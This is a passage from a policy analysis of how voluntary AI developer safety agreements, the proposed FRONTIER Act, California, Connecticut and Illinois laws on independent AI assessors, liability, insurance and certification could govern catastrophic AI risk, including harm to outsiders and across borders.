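These calculations involve only two developers, both of which can sign, and include only the developers' own losses. In the hypothetical, Elm and Oak stay out of the agreement and put pressure on the signatories, so it would probably hold over a narrower range of risks.

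### Promises that stop laws, and laws that stop promises

Companies may also sign an agreement to prevent the government from setting a target. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett studied this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), using pollution as their example. In their model, people who want a stricter law have to pay to organise a campaign, and companies can voluntarily cut pollution enough that the campaign is no longer worth the cost.

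Suppose a law would be worth $100 million to the public and a successful campaign for it would cost $30 million, leaving a net gain of $70 million. If companies voluntarily take measures worth $75 million to the public, the public does better to accept them than to campaign, and the companies avoid the stricter law. Maxwell and his co-authors showed that such a bargain can leave both sides better off. They also found that US companies' releases of toxic chemicals fell more where conservation groups had more members, which suggests that companies respond to the threat of a law.

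The bargain is worse for the public if companies can drop their measures after the bill fails. People would then get less than they expected and have to pay for another campaign. A safety agreement with penalties and a long notice period would be harder to drop than a simple pledge. It would also be more convincing to legislators, so it could be better at stopping a law. The public also needs to know what the law would have achieved, which is harder to judge for AI disasters than for measured chemical releases.

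A government target can in turn discourage voluntary promises. Once the law defines an acceptable risk, a developer's managers may see no reason to pay for anything safer, and its customers may stop asking for it. Developers would then do only what the law requires.

Signatories may, however, want a higher legal minimum. Ash, Birch and Cedar might ask the government to make 60 days of testing compulsory so that Elm and Oak lose their head start. Their agreement would have served as a trial for the law. Legislators would still have to ask whether the testing was worth its cost or mainly a way to burden smaller competitors.

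### The FRONTIER Act

H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is the American proposal closest to the compulsory part of the hypothetical. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed it on 23 July with five cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan.

Under the bill, an Under Secretary at the Department of Commerce would license independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that assess developers. Every developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain an IVO and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The IVO would report at least every six months on whether the developer was controlling catastrophic risk well enough. The bill covers models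 that a developer uses only internally as well as those it releases.

The standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon that the model helped to make. The government would therefore choose the outcome, as Hadfield and Clark propose, but it would not set a numerical limit on the risk. Two competent IVOs could weigh the benefits and risks differently, and a developer might hire the more optimistic one.

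To discourage lenient IVOs, the Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet the standard. The IVO could defend itself by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer failed to carry out. This is similar to a vigilant incentive, with the licence taking the place of the payment. The Under Secretary could also order extra assessments to check an IVO's findings and help discover what it had missed.

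An IVO could refer violations to the US attorney general and participating state attorneys general, but it could not fine a developer or stop a release itself. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend work on the model or its use, for up to 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days. Disobeying such an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

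For most other violations, the maximum is $1 million a day. In the earlier example of a developer that stood to gain $10 billion from an early release, fines at that rate would take 27 years to cancel the gain. The largest developers would probably worry more about court orders and suspensions.

The bill is weakest when an IVO finds a serious problem that does not yet threaten an imminent catastrophe. The developer must report what it intends to do, and the IVO must give an opinion on the plan. But the section's list of punishable violations does not include refusing to make the recommended changes, although the Under Secretary's rules might make some of those changes compulsory. Fathom (2026), which supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems early. Developers could partly fill this gap with a voluntary agreement to carry out their IVOs' recommendations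 by a deadline.

The bill could also turn some promises into legal duties. A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If Ash, Birch and Cedar each wrote the 60 days of testing into its framework, Birch's early release would break the law as well as the agreement. But Birch could remove the promise, as long as it published a justification within 30 days and the framework still met the government's minimum requirements.

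The bill would let an IVO subcontract part of an assessment while remaining responsible for it, so signatories with different IVOs might be able to use the same outside testers. The Under Secretary could also see an IVO's full report and supporting material on request. A very large developer would therefore face less additional scrutiny from signing an agreement than it would if compulsory inspections were weak.

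However, states would lose much of their power to go beyond the federal minimum, because the bill would stop them from imposing new obligations on developers concerning transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws this ban targets. The ban applies to states and local governments, so developers could probably still agree among themselves to do more than the bill requires.

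LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that on 17 September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said the bill could join a larger package eligible for a vote in December. It is unclear whether the hearing took place, and there is no sign that the bill had become law by December 2026.

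### California's voluntary assessors

California already has a law on IVOs, SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, though some earlier commentary says the bill failed. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for choosing IVOs and the procedures for suspending them. The criteria must cover IVOs' expertise in assessing AI risks and their independence from the companies they assess. Those companies may pay the IVO at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

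SB 813 sets no safety outcome for developers to reach. Each applicant for designation as an IVO proposes its own measures and methods, which the agency can consider when making its decision. An IVO has no power to punish developers, and SB 813 does not require them to hire one. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* therefore goes too far when it describes SB 813 and its companion law as preventing AI companies from being solely responsible for evaluating their own technology.

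An earlier version of SB 813 was much closer to a regulatory market. According to the legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. These organisations could have certified AI models and withdrawn certificates from those that did not meet their requirements. Certification would have given developers some protection in court.

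A later version of the bill nearly had two layers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes audits that would have checked compliance with state law, and assessments against an "advanced safety standard". The state would have developed the higher standard, so it was not an agreement between developers. Amendments on 24 August removed the provisions on minimum and advanced standards, as well as a proposed state commission. BSA, which had objected to those provisions, welcomed the changes but still thought it was too early for a California framework for IVOs.

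The final law requires the agency to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to advise on standards and procedures. Their discussions might help developers write a common testing promise, but the law has no provisions for writing or enforcing one.

The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. Mondaq explains that from 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls that AI companies need in order to comply with California law. An auditor can't evaluate its own earlier work or take on an audit if a financial interest would likely affect its judgement. It must also keep its reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove it from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. These penalties apply to auditors, and AB 1405 doesn't require developers to hire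 an auditor either.

Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26, signed on 18 September, moved the deadline for the IVO criteria forward to 1 May 2027. Mondaq gives two different deadlines for the registry of auditors, 1 May and 1 December 2027. The order also required the agency to make recommendations by 16 November 2026 on placing IVOs inside leading AI companies, having them verify companies' safety frameworks, and creating a government-verified "kill switch". These measures would bring California closer to compulsory oversight, but the order required only recommendations on them.

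### Connecticut, Illinois and the White House

Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, kept an element that California dropped. Kalkar and colleagues report that it created a pilot programme in which the state can choose up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against its risk standards. The pilot could show whether different assessors reach similar conclusions when they apply the same standards. That evidence would be useful for a regulatory market, where developers might look for the assessor with the most favourable interpretation.

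Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, will require large developers of the most advanced models to have annual independent audits concerning catastrophic risk, starting in 2028. Kalkar and colleagues say that qualified professionals will carry out the audits, but mention no special licence. Illinois will therefore not create a licensed group of assessors. California is creating one, but developers there won't be required to use it.

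Other states have made less progress. Virginia has asked a commission to study whether IVOs would be useful, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with its internal controls and external auditors, is the closest recent example of such a voluntary agreement. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable, although President Trump called it "morally binding". The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) that Trump planned to name someone to oversee it. An overseer could embarrass a company that ignored the accord but could not impose a contractual penalty.

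The accord is separate from the voluntary framework for government reviews of advanced AI systems under an executive order of 2 June. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump on 9 September to publish that framework. Competitors can't rely on each other to follow rules they haven't seen, and outsiders can't judge whether the rules are strict enough to justify delaying a law.

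The table compares the main laws and proposals with the accord.

| Measure | Who sets the standard? | Is assessment compulsory? | Who licenses the assessor? | Can the assessor punish developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Congress, with detailed rules from Commerce | Yes; very large developers need an IVO | Commerce | No; it refers cases to officials |
| California SB 813 | No required safety outcome; IVOs propose methods | No | Government Operations Agency designates IVOs | No |
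| California AB 1405 | Other state laws; AB 1405 sets rules for auditors | No | Government Operations Agency registers auditors | No |
| California Order N-9-26 | Sets none; speeds up SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | Same agency | No |
| Connecticut pilot | State | No general requirement reported | State selects up to five IVOs | No such power reported |
| Illinois SB 315 | State requires audits concerning catastrophic risk | Yes, from 2028 for large developers | No special licence reported | No such power reported |
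| White House Accord | Signatories agree to a set of controls | No | Nobody | No |

### The missing connection

The United States has begun to build the market for assessors. California and Connecticut have ways to choose them, and the Illinois audits will create some compulsory demand from 2028. Only the FRONTIER Act, which is still a proposal, would combine a national safety outcome, licences for assessors and a duty for the largest developers to hire a licensed assessor.

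Even if the proposal passed, IVOs would have less power than Hadfield and Clark's private regulators, which can impose requirements and collect fines. IVOs would inspect developers and recommend changes, and public officials and courts would impose penalties. Developers could give an IVO more power by contract, but none of these measures requires them to.

The voluntary accord is also incomplete. It has signatories and calls for auditors, but it has no common enforcer and no penalty for breaking it. The companies could add both in separate contracts, though the antitrust problems described earlier would apply.

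None of these measures yet specifies when an assessor may use evidence from a compulsory inspection to enforce a voluntary agreement between companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could impose reasonable confidentiality requirements on its IVO, and these might prevent the IVO from telling Ash and Cedar that Birch had cut its testing short. The three companies could address this by agreeing, when they sign, that the IVO may tell the others whether each company has kept its promise.

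## Can private enforcement deal with harm to outsiders?

Suppose a delivery drone crashes into a busy street because of a fault in its navigation software. If the authorities ground all drones while they investigate, rival drone makers lose sales. The delivery company that owns the drone loses it and perhaps some contracts, and a pedestrian ends up in hospital. The software developer's carelessness has hurt all three, but they had very different chances to protect themselves beforehand.

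Bova and colleagues point out that an AI disaster might hurt every developer by provoking a government backlash and an "AI winter", a long slump in funding and interest. They find that when a disaster affects all developers, the dilemma zone grows and regulators can deter unsafe conduct more easily. Rival developers also have more reason to sign a safety agreement. If either of two unsafe developers can cause a disaster that ruins both, each escapes with a probability of (1 − p_r)² instead of 1 − p_r. With a speed advantage of 1.5, they then do better by both being safe at any risk above 0.18, compared with 0.33 when disasters are separate.

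The delivery company had a contract, so it could have asked for proof of testing, a warranty or a promise of compensation before it bought the drone. Ordinary customers have less bargaining power. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that software companies sell their products as is and disclaim all liability in long contracts that consumers can hardly negotiate. Makers of physical products did the same until courts threw out their disclaimers. A bank or hospital might get better terms from an AI developer, but someone with a cheap monthly subscription probably won't.

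The pedestrian did not buy or sign anything, so the agreement and the contract help her only if they happen to require as much care as she needs.

### How far an agreement falls short

The race model does not include harm to outsiders, but one extra term can add it. Neither Han and colleagues nor Bova and colleagues derive the boundary that follows, so it is an extension of their work.

In the units used before, two safe developers get 1 between them, and two unsafe ones get s × (1 − p_r) on average. Developers therefore gain from a safety agreement only if p_r is above 1 − 1/s.

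Now suppose a disaster also costs outsiders e times the prize. Their average loss per round is s × p_r × e, and society as a whole does better with two safe developers when

1 > s × (1 − p_r) − s × p_r × e, or p_r > (1 − 1/s)/(1 + e).

| Cost to outsiders (e) | Society wants safety above a risk of (s = 1.5) | The same, for s = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
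| 9 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The first row also marks the boundary above which developers would sign. With a risk of 0.25, a speed advantage of 1.5, and the usual prize of 10,000 and 100 steps, two safe developers share 100 per round and two unsafe ones share 112.5. The developers therefore have no reason to sign. If a disaster costs outsiders as much as the prize, they lose 37.5 per round on average. Society then gets 75 per round, compared with 100 if both developers were safe.

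Better detection doesn't help here. A regulator that caught every breach would have no promise to enforce, because neither developer would make one.

These figures exaggerate the gap if outsiders also benefit from AI. Suppose new AI is worth k times the prize to outsiders, and a disaster would destroy this benefit too. Society's boundary then becomes (1 − 1/s) × (1 + k)/(1 + k + e). If outsiders stand to gain as much as developers (k = 1), the boundary rises from 0.17 to 0.22 for e = 1, and from 0.03 to 0.06 for e = 9. A gap remains because developers still ignore the harm a disaster would do to outsiders.

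Bova and colleagues simulated a regulatory market with and without harm to outsiders. When the harm was about 20 per cent of what society gains from getting new AI capabilities as soon as possible, the market improved welfare significantly more than it did without any. Developers behaved the same way in both cases because the harm didn't reduce their own payoffs. The welfare gain was larger only because each disaster the market prevented would have hurt more people. Over-regulation matters little once the harm to outsiders is large enough, so Bova and colleagues think a government could then justify paying regulators more and aiming for a higher detection rate.

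Counting harm to outsiders could change the conclusion of one of their own examples. They imagine large language models with a risk of disaster from misinformation of around 50 per cent and a speed advantage of around 4. On these guesses, the technology mostly falls below the dilemma zone, and a regulatory market would mainly bring over-regulation. But misinformation hurts many people who never used the model. By the formula above, society would want safety at that risk once the harm to outsiders exceeded half the prize.

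### Could outsiders pay for safety?

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the people who cause a harm and the people who suffer it can sometimes solve the problem by bargaining. If neighbours lose more from a bar's late music than the bar earns by playing it, they can pay the bar to stop. If the law requires quiet, the bar doesn't earn enough from the music to buy the neighbours' consent. When bargaining costs nothing, the music stops in both cases, and the law only determines whether the neighbours have to pay for quiet.

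Such a bargain is possible in the race at a risk of 0.25. Suppose the developers would gain $1.25 billion by skipping safety work, which would cost 10 million households an average of $375 each, or $3.75 billion in total. If every household paid the developers $200 to be careful, everyone would be better off.

The households would probably struggle to arrange this. Each would get the same protection whether or not it paid, so each would be tempted to leave the payment to others. Someone would have to collect 10 million contributions from people who don't know how much danger they are in. The developers, who know more about the danger, would have a reason to exaggerate it. They might even announce a reckless project in the hope that people would pay them to drop it.

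Coase knew that real bargaining is expensive, and when it is, the starting rule matters a great deal. If developers are allowed to race until somebody pays them to stop, they will race. If they need the households' permission, they can offer each household at most $125 for a risk that costs it $375, so they will have to be careful. A government target works much like the second rule, without the need to negotiate with 10 million households.

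### Pressure from customers, investors and the public

Developers might care about harm to outsiders because customers may leave a company that has hurt someone, staff may resign, and investors may sell their shares. An investor who also owns shares in power companies has a direct reason to worry about a model that could help an attacker shut down the grid.

Let i be the loss that such reactions impose on developers after a disaster, beyond the loss of the prize itself and measured as a multiple of the prize. Developers would then sign an agreement at any risk above (1 − 1/s)/(1 + i), which matches what society wants only if i equals e. Suppose the harm to outsiders is nine times the prize, so e is 9, and developers end up bearing a tenth of that harm, so i is 0.9. For a speed advantage of 1.5, the risk above which developers would sign falls from 0.33 to 0.18. This is an improvement, but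 society wants safety at any risk above 0.03.

The pressure also tends to be weakest where outsiders need it most. Customers notice when a product fails them, but they may never learn that it helped someone attack a stranger. If many developers sell similar models, the public may not know which one to blame. Blame then falls on the whole industry, so the careless developer bears only part of it. An agreement can help because every member has a reason to protect the industry's reputation, but this also gives members a reason to keep accidents quiet.

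### Making developers pay for the harm

Liability is a legal way to deal with harm to outsiders. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that AI companies should pay for the harm they cause. It says that under current American law, a victim usually has to prove that the developer failed to take a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm. New technology may have few well-established precautions, so a developer can do a lot of damage without being liable.

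If developers had to pay for all the harm whether or not they were careless, i would equal e. They would then want an agreement at exactly the risks where society wants safety. Liability could therefore make voluntary agreements much more useful.

Victims have started to sue. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, Wolf River Electric, a solar panel installer, is suing Google for $110 million, claiming that incorrect search results cost it $24 million in sales in 2024. Its customers read the results, so the company could find out what had gone wrong and whom to sue. A household that lost power after a cyberattack would have to show that the attacker used an AI model, which model it was, and that the developer could have prevented the attack.

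A company can't pay more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to care about harm beyond that amount, a problem the legal scholar Steven Shavell analysed in 1986. Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion and could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. A safety measure costing $2 billion would cut the chance of the disaster from 2 to 1 per cent. This would save society $10 billion on average but the developer only $1 billion, so the developer does without it. In the race model, suppose a disaster costs outsiders nine times the prize and the developers' other assets are worth only as much as the prize. Full liability then lowers their boundary only to 0.17.

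Noema suggests punitive damages, which exceed the harm a victim suffered. Suppose the same carelessness causes 50 small accidents for every $1 trillion disaster. If courts added $18 billion to the damages for each small accident, the developer would pay the missing $900 billion in instalments. The $2 billion safety measure would then save the developer $10 billion on average, so the developer would buy it. But this works only if small accidents come first and have the same cause. If a model causes no accidents until somebody uses it to make a biological weapon, courts have no earlier cases in which to award punitive damages. Judges would also have to estimate the size of a disaster that hadn't happened.

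Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes another proposal, in which each AI developer would be liable for part of the cost of its competitors' catastrophic failures. Companies would then have a reason to watch each other, and might insure each other or agree to share methods for keeping AI systems under control. Many of the largest US law firms already insure each other, although they compete fiercely and could buy ordinary policies.

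This proposal comes closer than the others to fixing voluntary agreements, because it turns harm to outsiders into harm to other developers, which an agreement can deal with. But five developers worth $100 billion each still can't pay for a $1 trillion disaster, and careful developers may resent paying for careless ones. Developers would also be unlikely to accept such a large liability unless a law required it.

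### Insurers as private regulators

AI Frontiers prefers mandatory liability insurance to verifiers whom developers choose and pay. A developer would still be its insurer's customer, but an insurer that underestimated the danger would lose its own money, so it would have a reason to inspect developers properly and charge careless ones more. If a safety measure halved a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $10 billion accident, it would cut the insurer's average costs by $50 million a year, and the insurer could pass some of that saving on to the developer.

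In a blog post from the Institute for Law & AI, an author who works for an AI insurance start-up argues that insurers can even correct for externalities. Fireproofing a house also protects the houses next door. Suppose it costs $5,000 and saves the owner $3,000 and the neighbours $4,000 in expected damage. The owner won't do it alone, but an insurer that covers the whole street saves $7,000 and can afford to pay for it. The argument applies to AI only if the same insurer would have to pay the victims of an AI disaster, through either the developer's liability policy or the victims' own policies.

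If a developer isn't liable for harm, its insurer has little reason to care about victims the policy doesn't cover. The Institute for Law & AI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) make this point about a Californian proposal to use insurance as a policy tool. A liability policy pays only what the developer would otherwise owe, so if developers owe nothing, premiums won't reflect the harm.

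Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, doubt that insurers would make AI safer even with liability in place. Their evidence comes from cybersecurity. In 2002, California passed the first US law requiring companies to report data breaches. Customers sued, and companies bought insurance against the lawsuits. In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to help this market grow. The hope was that insurers would learn which security measures worked and offer discounts for adopting them, as they do for sprinklers and smoke detectors.

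The market grew, but mostly without the discounts. Insurers relied on long questionnaires, which couldn't show whether a company had set up its security properly. A company might truthfully report that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, but forget that some old accounts didn't have it. Most insurers based prices on a company's revenue and industry, so better security did little to lower the premium. A wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 took insurers by surprise, and they raised prices sharply.

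Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same or worse with AI. Insurers have little data on past harm, the technology changes quickly, and most insurers lack the skills to inspect a model. Many businesses also rely on the same few models, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. Insurers usually respond to such risks by excluding them or limiting how much cover they sell, which would leave the worst disasters uninsured.

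Insurers have already begun to withdraw from covering AI. Tech Policy Press cites a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns that a lack of insurance could become a serious barrier to AI adoption. A law requiring developers to buy insurance would act as a ban if nobody would sell it to them.

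Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge that cyber insurers sometimes require companies to adopt specific measures, such as multi-factor authentication, to qualify for a policy. Insurers can therefore help spread a simple measure once everyone agrees it works. They seem much worse at discovering which measures work, and AI developers need more help with that.

Private regulators might give insurers the information they lack. CSIS considers insurers' main problem to be that they can't see which models their customers use, how customers manage those models, or whether the safeguards customers claim to have are real. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to check such things. A regulator with access to a developer's systems could check them and report to the insurer, which could set its price accordingly. But developers would need to let the regulator share what it found,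 and an insurer would have to trust a regulator that its own customer had chosen.

Insurance has the same weakness as liability when a disaster is large enough. If a policy pays up to $20 billion, the insurer has no reason to care whether a disaster costs $20 billion or $1 trillion. And because disasters are rare, an insurer that charges too little may look successful for years.

Catastrophe bonds would at least ensure that there is money to cover the losses. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes how a developer would set up a separate legal entity to sell bonds to investors and hold their money in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors regularly for taking the risk. If a catastrophe of an agreed kind happened, they would lose money, which would go towards the losses. A government could require such a bond before licensing a developer, much as it requires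 operators of nuclear plants and offshore rigs to be able to pay for accidents. If a careful developer could pay investors 1 per cent a year for the risk and a careless one 3 per cent, the careful developer would save $200 million a year on a $10 billion bond. But investors would have as much trouble as insurers in telling careful developers from careless ones.

Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure against disasters that no private insurer will cover. Developers that train models above a certain level of effective computing power would have to join the scheme and pay a fee for each training run, based on its risk. Trout recommends basing the fee on that computing power, which is much easier to measure than safety. But if the fee depended on computing power alone, a careful developer and a careless one would pay the same for equally large runs. Such a fee might discourage large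 runs without rewarding anyone for doing them safely, which is the fault that Schwarcz and Wolff find with premiums based on revenue.

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should require audits, tests and reports of harm before accidents happen, instead of waiting for insurers to solve the problem. In 2022, two decades after the first Californian law, the US government passed a law to collect data on cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Rules made in advance can also be weak. In a later post, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff note that California's SB 53 requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards but limits financial penalties to $1 million.

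### Trading certification for protection from lawsuits

The policy analyst Dean Ball would instead offer developers protection from liability. *Liability for misuse of models* summarises his proposal. The government would license private bodies to set standards and certify developers. Participation would be voluntary, but developers that took part would be safe from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. Ball calls this "private governance" and, according to AI Frontiers, likens it to the supervision of banks.

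Offering protection from lawsuits in return for certification gives developers a reason to accept oversight even where they would gain nothing from an agreement with each other. In the race at a risk of 0.25, they would refuse to sign a safety agreement but might accept certification to avoid lawsuits. Society would also give up little if the lawsuits were unlikely to succeed anyway, which is often the case when victims must prove that a well-established precaution would have saved them.

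But developers value protection from lawsuits only as far as they fear being sued, and that fear also gives them a reason to be careful. Suppose a certified model still has a 1 per cent chance of enabling $10 billion of harm, and another $20 million of safety work would halve that chance. A developer that had to pay for the harm would do the work, because it would reduce the expected damages by $50 million. A developer with full protection would save nothing and probably wouldn't do it. Developers would then do no more than the certifier's standard required, and victims would lose their compensation.

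Protection from lawsuits does no harm if the standard already requires every precaution worth its cost. But if the standard is too low or out of date, developers have no other incentive to do better. Because developers choose their certifier, a certifier that raised its standard to protect outsiders might lose business. The protection also undermines the case for insurance, since developers that can't be sued don't need liability cover.

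The laws states have passed are more cautious. The final text of California's SB 813 makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from a model, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Mondaq thinks courts may count an audit in the company's favour, but the exact meaning is unclear. AI Frontiers reports that certification in Connecticut will help companies in court but not protect them completely. Both approaches leave developers some reason to go beyond the standard, but make certification less attractive.

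### Who chooses the target

Hadfield and Clark have a simpler way to protect outsiders: governments should set the targets. The pedestrian isn't the drone maker's customer, but she has a say in those targets because she can vote. In their example of models that might help someone make a biological weapon, almost none of the potential victims would have a contract with the developer. The government would set the limit to protect them, and private firms would only work out how to test for it.

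Whether private enforcement protects outsiders therefore depends partly on who decides how much risk is acceptable. A private regulator that enforces a public target can protect outsiders without caring about them, because the government has already made that decision. When developers set the terms of an agreement, or insurers set the limits of a policy, private companies make the decision. Better enforcement then makes companies follow the standard more reliably, but nobody set that standard to protect outsiders.

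In the race model, a target also binds developers that would never have signed an agreement, so the detection rate matters again. With a penalty that halves the safe speed, the detection rate that best suits developers is about 0.65, as before. A rate of about 0.72 makes them act safely when the risk is above 0.17, which is what society wants if a disaster would do outsiders as much harm as the prize is worth. A rate of about 0.76 is enough if the harm would be nine times as large. A regulator that is slightly better at detection can therefore protect outsiders from far more harm, provided that every developer has to obey it.

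The government must estimate the harm with some care. On the same figures, if it chose a rate of 0.76 but outsiders faced no danger, developers would do unnecessary safety work at every risk from 0.03 to 0.33.

Governments may also choose badly. The households in the earlier example would each lose $375, which is probably too little to make most of them write to a politician, while a handful of developers with $1.25 billion at stake can afford many lobbyists. The problem that hinders bargaining therefore also hinders lawmaking, although people only need to vote for protection and don't have to pay for it individually.

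It is also hard for governments to set targets for some harms. They can count car accidents and tighten the limit if there are too many, but they can't wait for biological attacks to find out whether their limit on dangerous models was strict enough, so they have to rely on expert judgement.

### Harm across borders

Voters in one country can't elect the government of another, so a national target may leave out most of the people a disaster would hurt. A government that counted only its own residents would ignore harm to everyone else, as developers ignore harm to outsiders. Suppose a disaster would do outsiders harm equal to nine times the prize, and a tenth of those outsiders live in the developer's own country. That government would want safety only when the risk was above 0.18, while one that counted everyone would want it above 0.03.

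A country with no leading developers, by contrast, faces the danger without sharing the rewards of development, so it may want much stricter rules than it can impose. It can keep a model off its market until a regulator it trusts has approved the model, which is how Hadfield and Clark expect a global market to work. They add that poorer countries could rely on regulators that richer countries had already checked. This protects people from models sold in their own country, but not from an attacker abroad who uses a model sold elsewhere.

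An international target would cover everyone, but governments struggle to agree on one. Hadfield and Clark describe an effort to harmonise rules for medical devices that began in 1992 and failed after twenty years. Bova and colleagues cite 2023 work by von Ingersleben-Seip, which found that countries had adopted common technical standards for AI but not ethical ones, because their values differed too much. Private regulators working in many countries could reduce the cost of obeying different rules, but they couldn't make a government adopt a stricter target than it wanted.

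Differences between countries also weaken existing rules. Bova and colleagues assume that good regulators affect all developers equally, but acknowledge that this fails if some countries demand less. Suppose two developers are in different countries, and only one country sets a strict target. If an unsafe developer has a 25 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster with two unsafe developers is about 44 per cent. The strict country cuts this to 25 per cent, but its own developer probably loses the race. Bova and colleagues doubt that a large economy would accept such a loss to an economic rival.

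Governments might instead promise to be strict if others are too. Bova and colleagues suggest that a regulatory market could make such a promise more believable, since a government could point to the system it would use to keep its word. This would resemble the agreement between developers, but with countries as the signatories. Outsiders would do better under it because each government would consider harm to at least its own citizens. The governments would still need to agree roughly on how dangerous AI is. Access to trade might persuade some of them to join. When China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, it had to change how it managed state-owned companies and strengthen its protection of intellectual property, though Hadfield and Clark note that experts dispute whether the changes have lasted.

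Some developers will stay outside any agreement or licensing system. A group might work in a country with no rules, or adapt a model someone else has published. Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and penalizing the developer will not remove the copies. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments will need other tools against people who misuse such models. A government target can still require developers to have a model tested before they publish it, since a private regulator can do very little afterwards.
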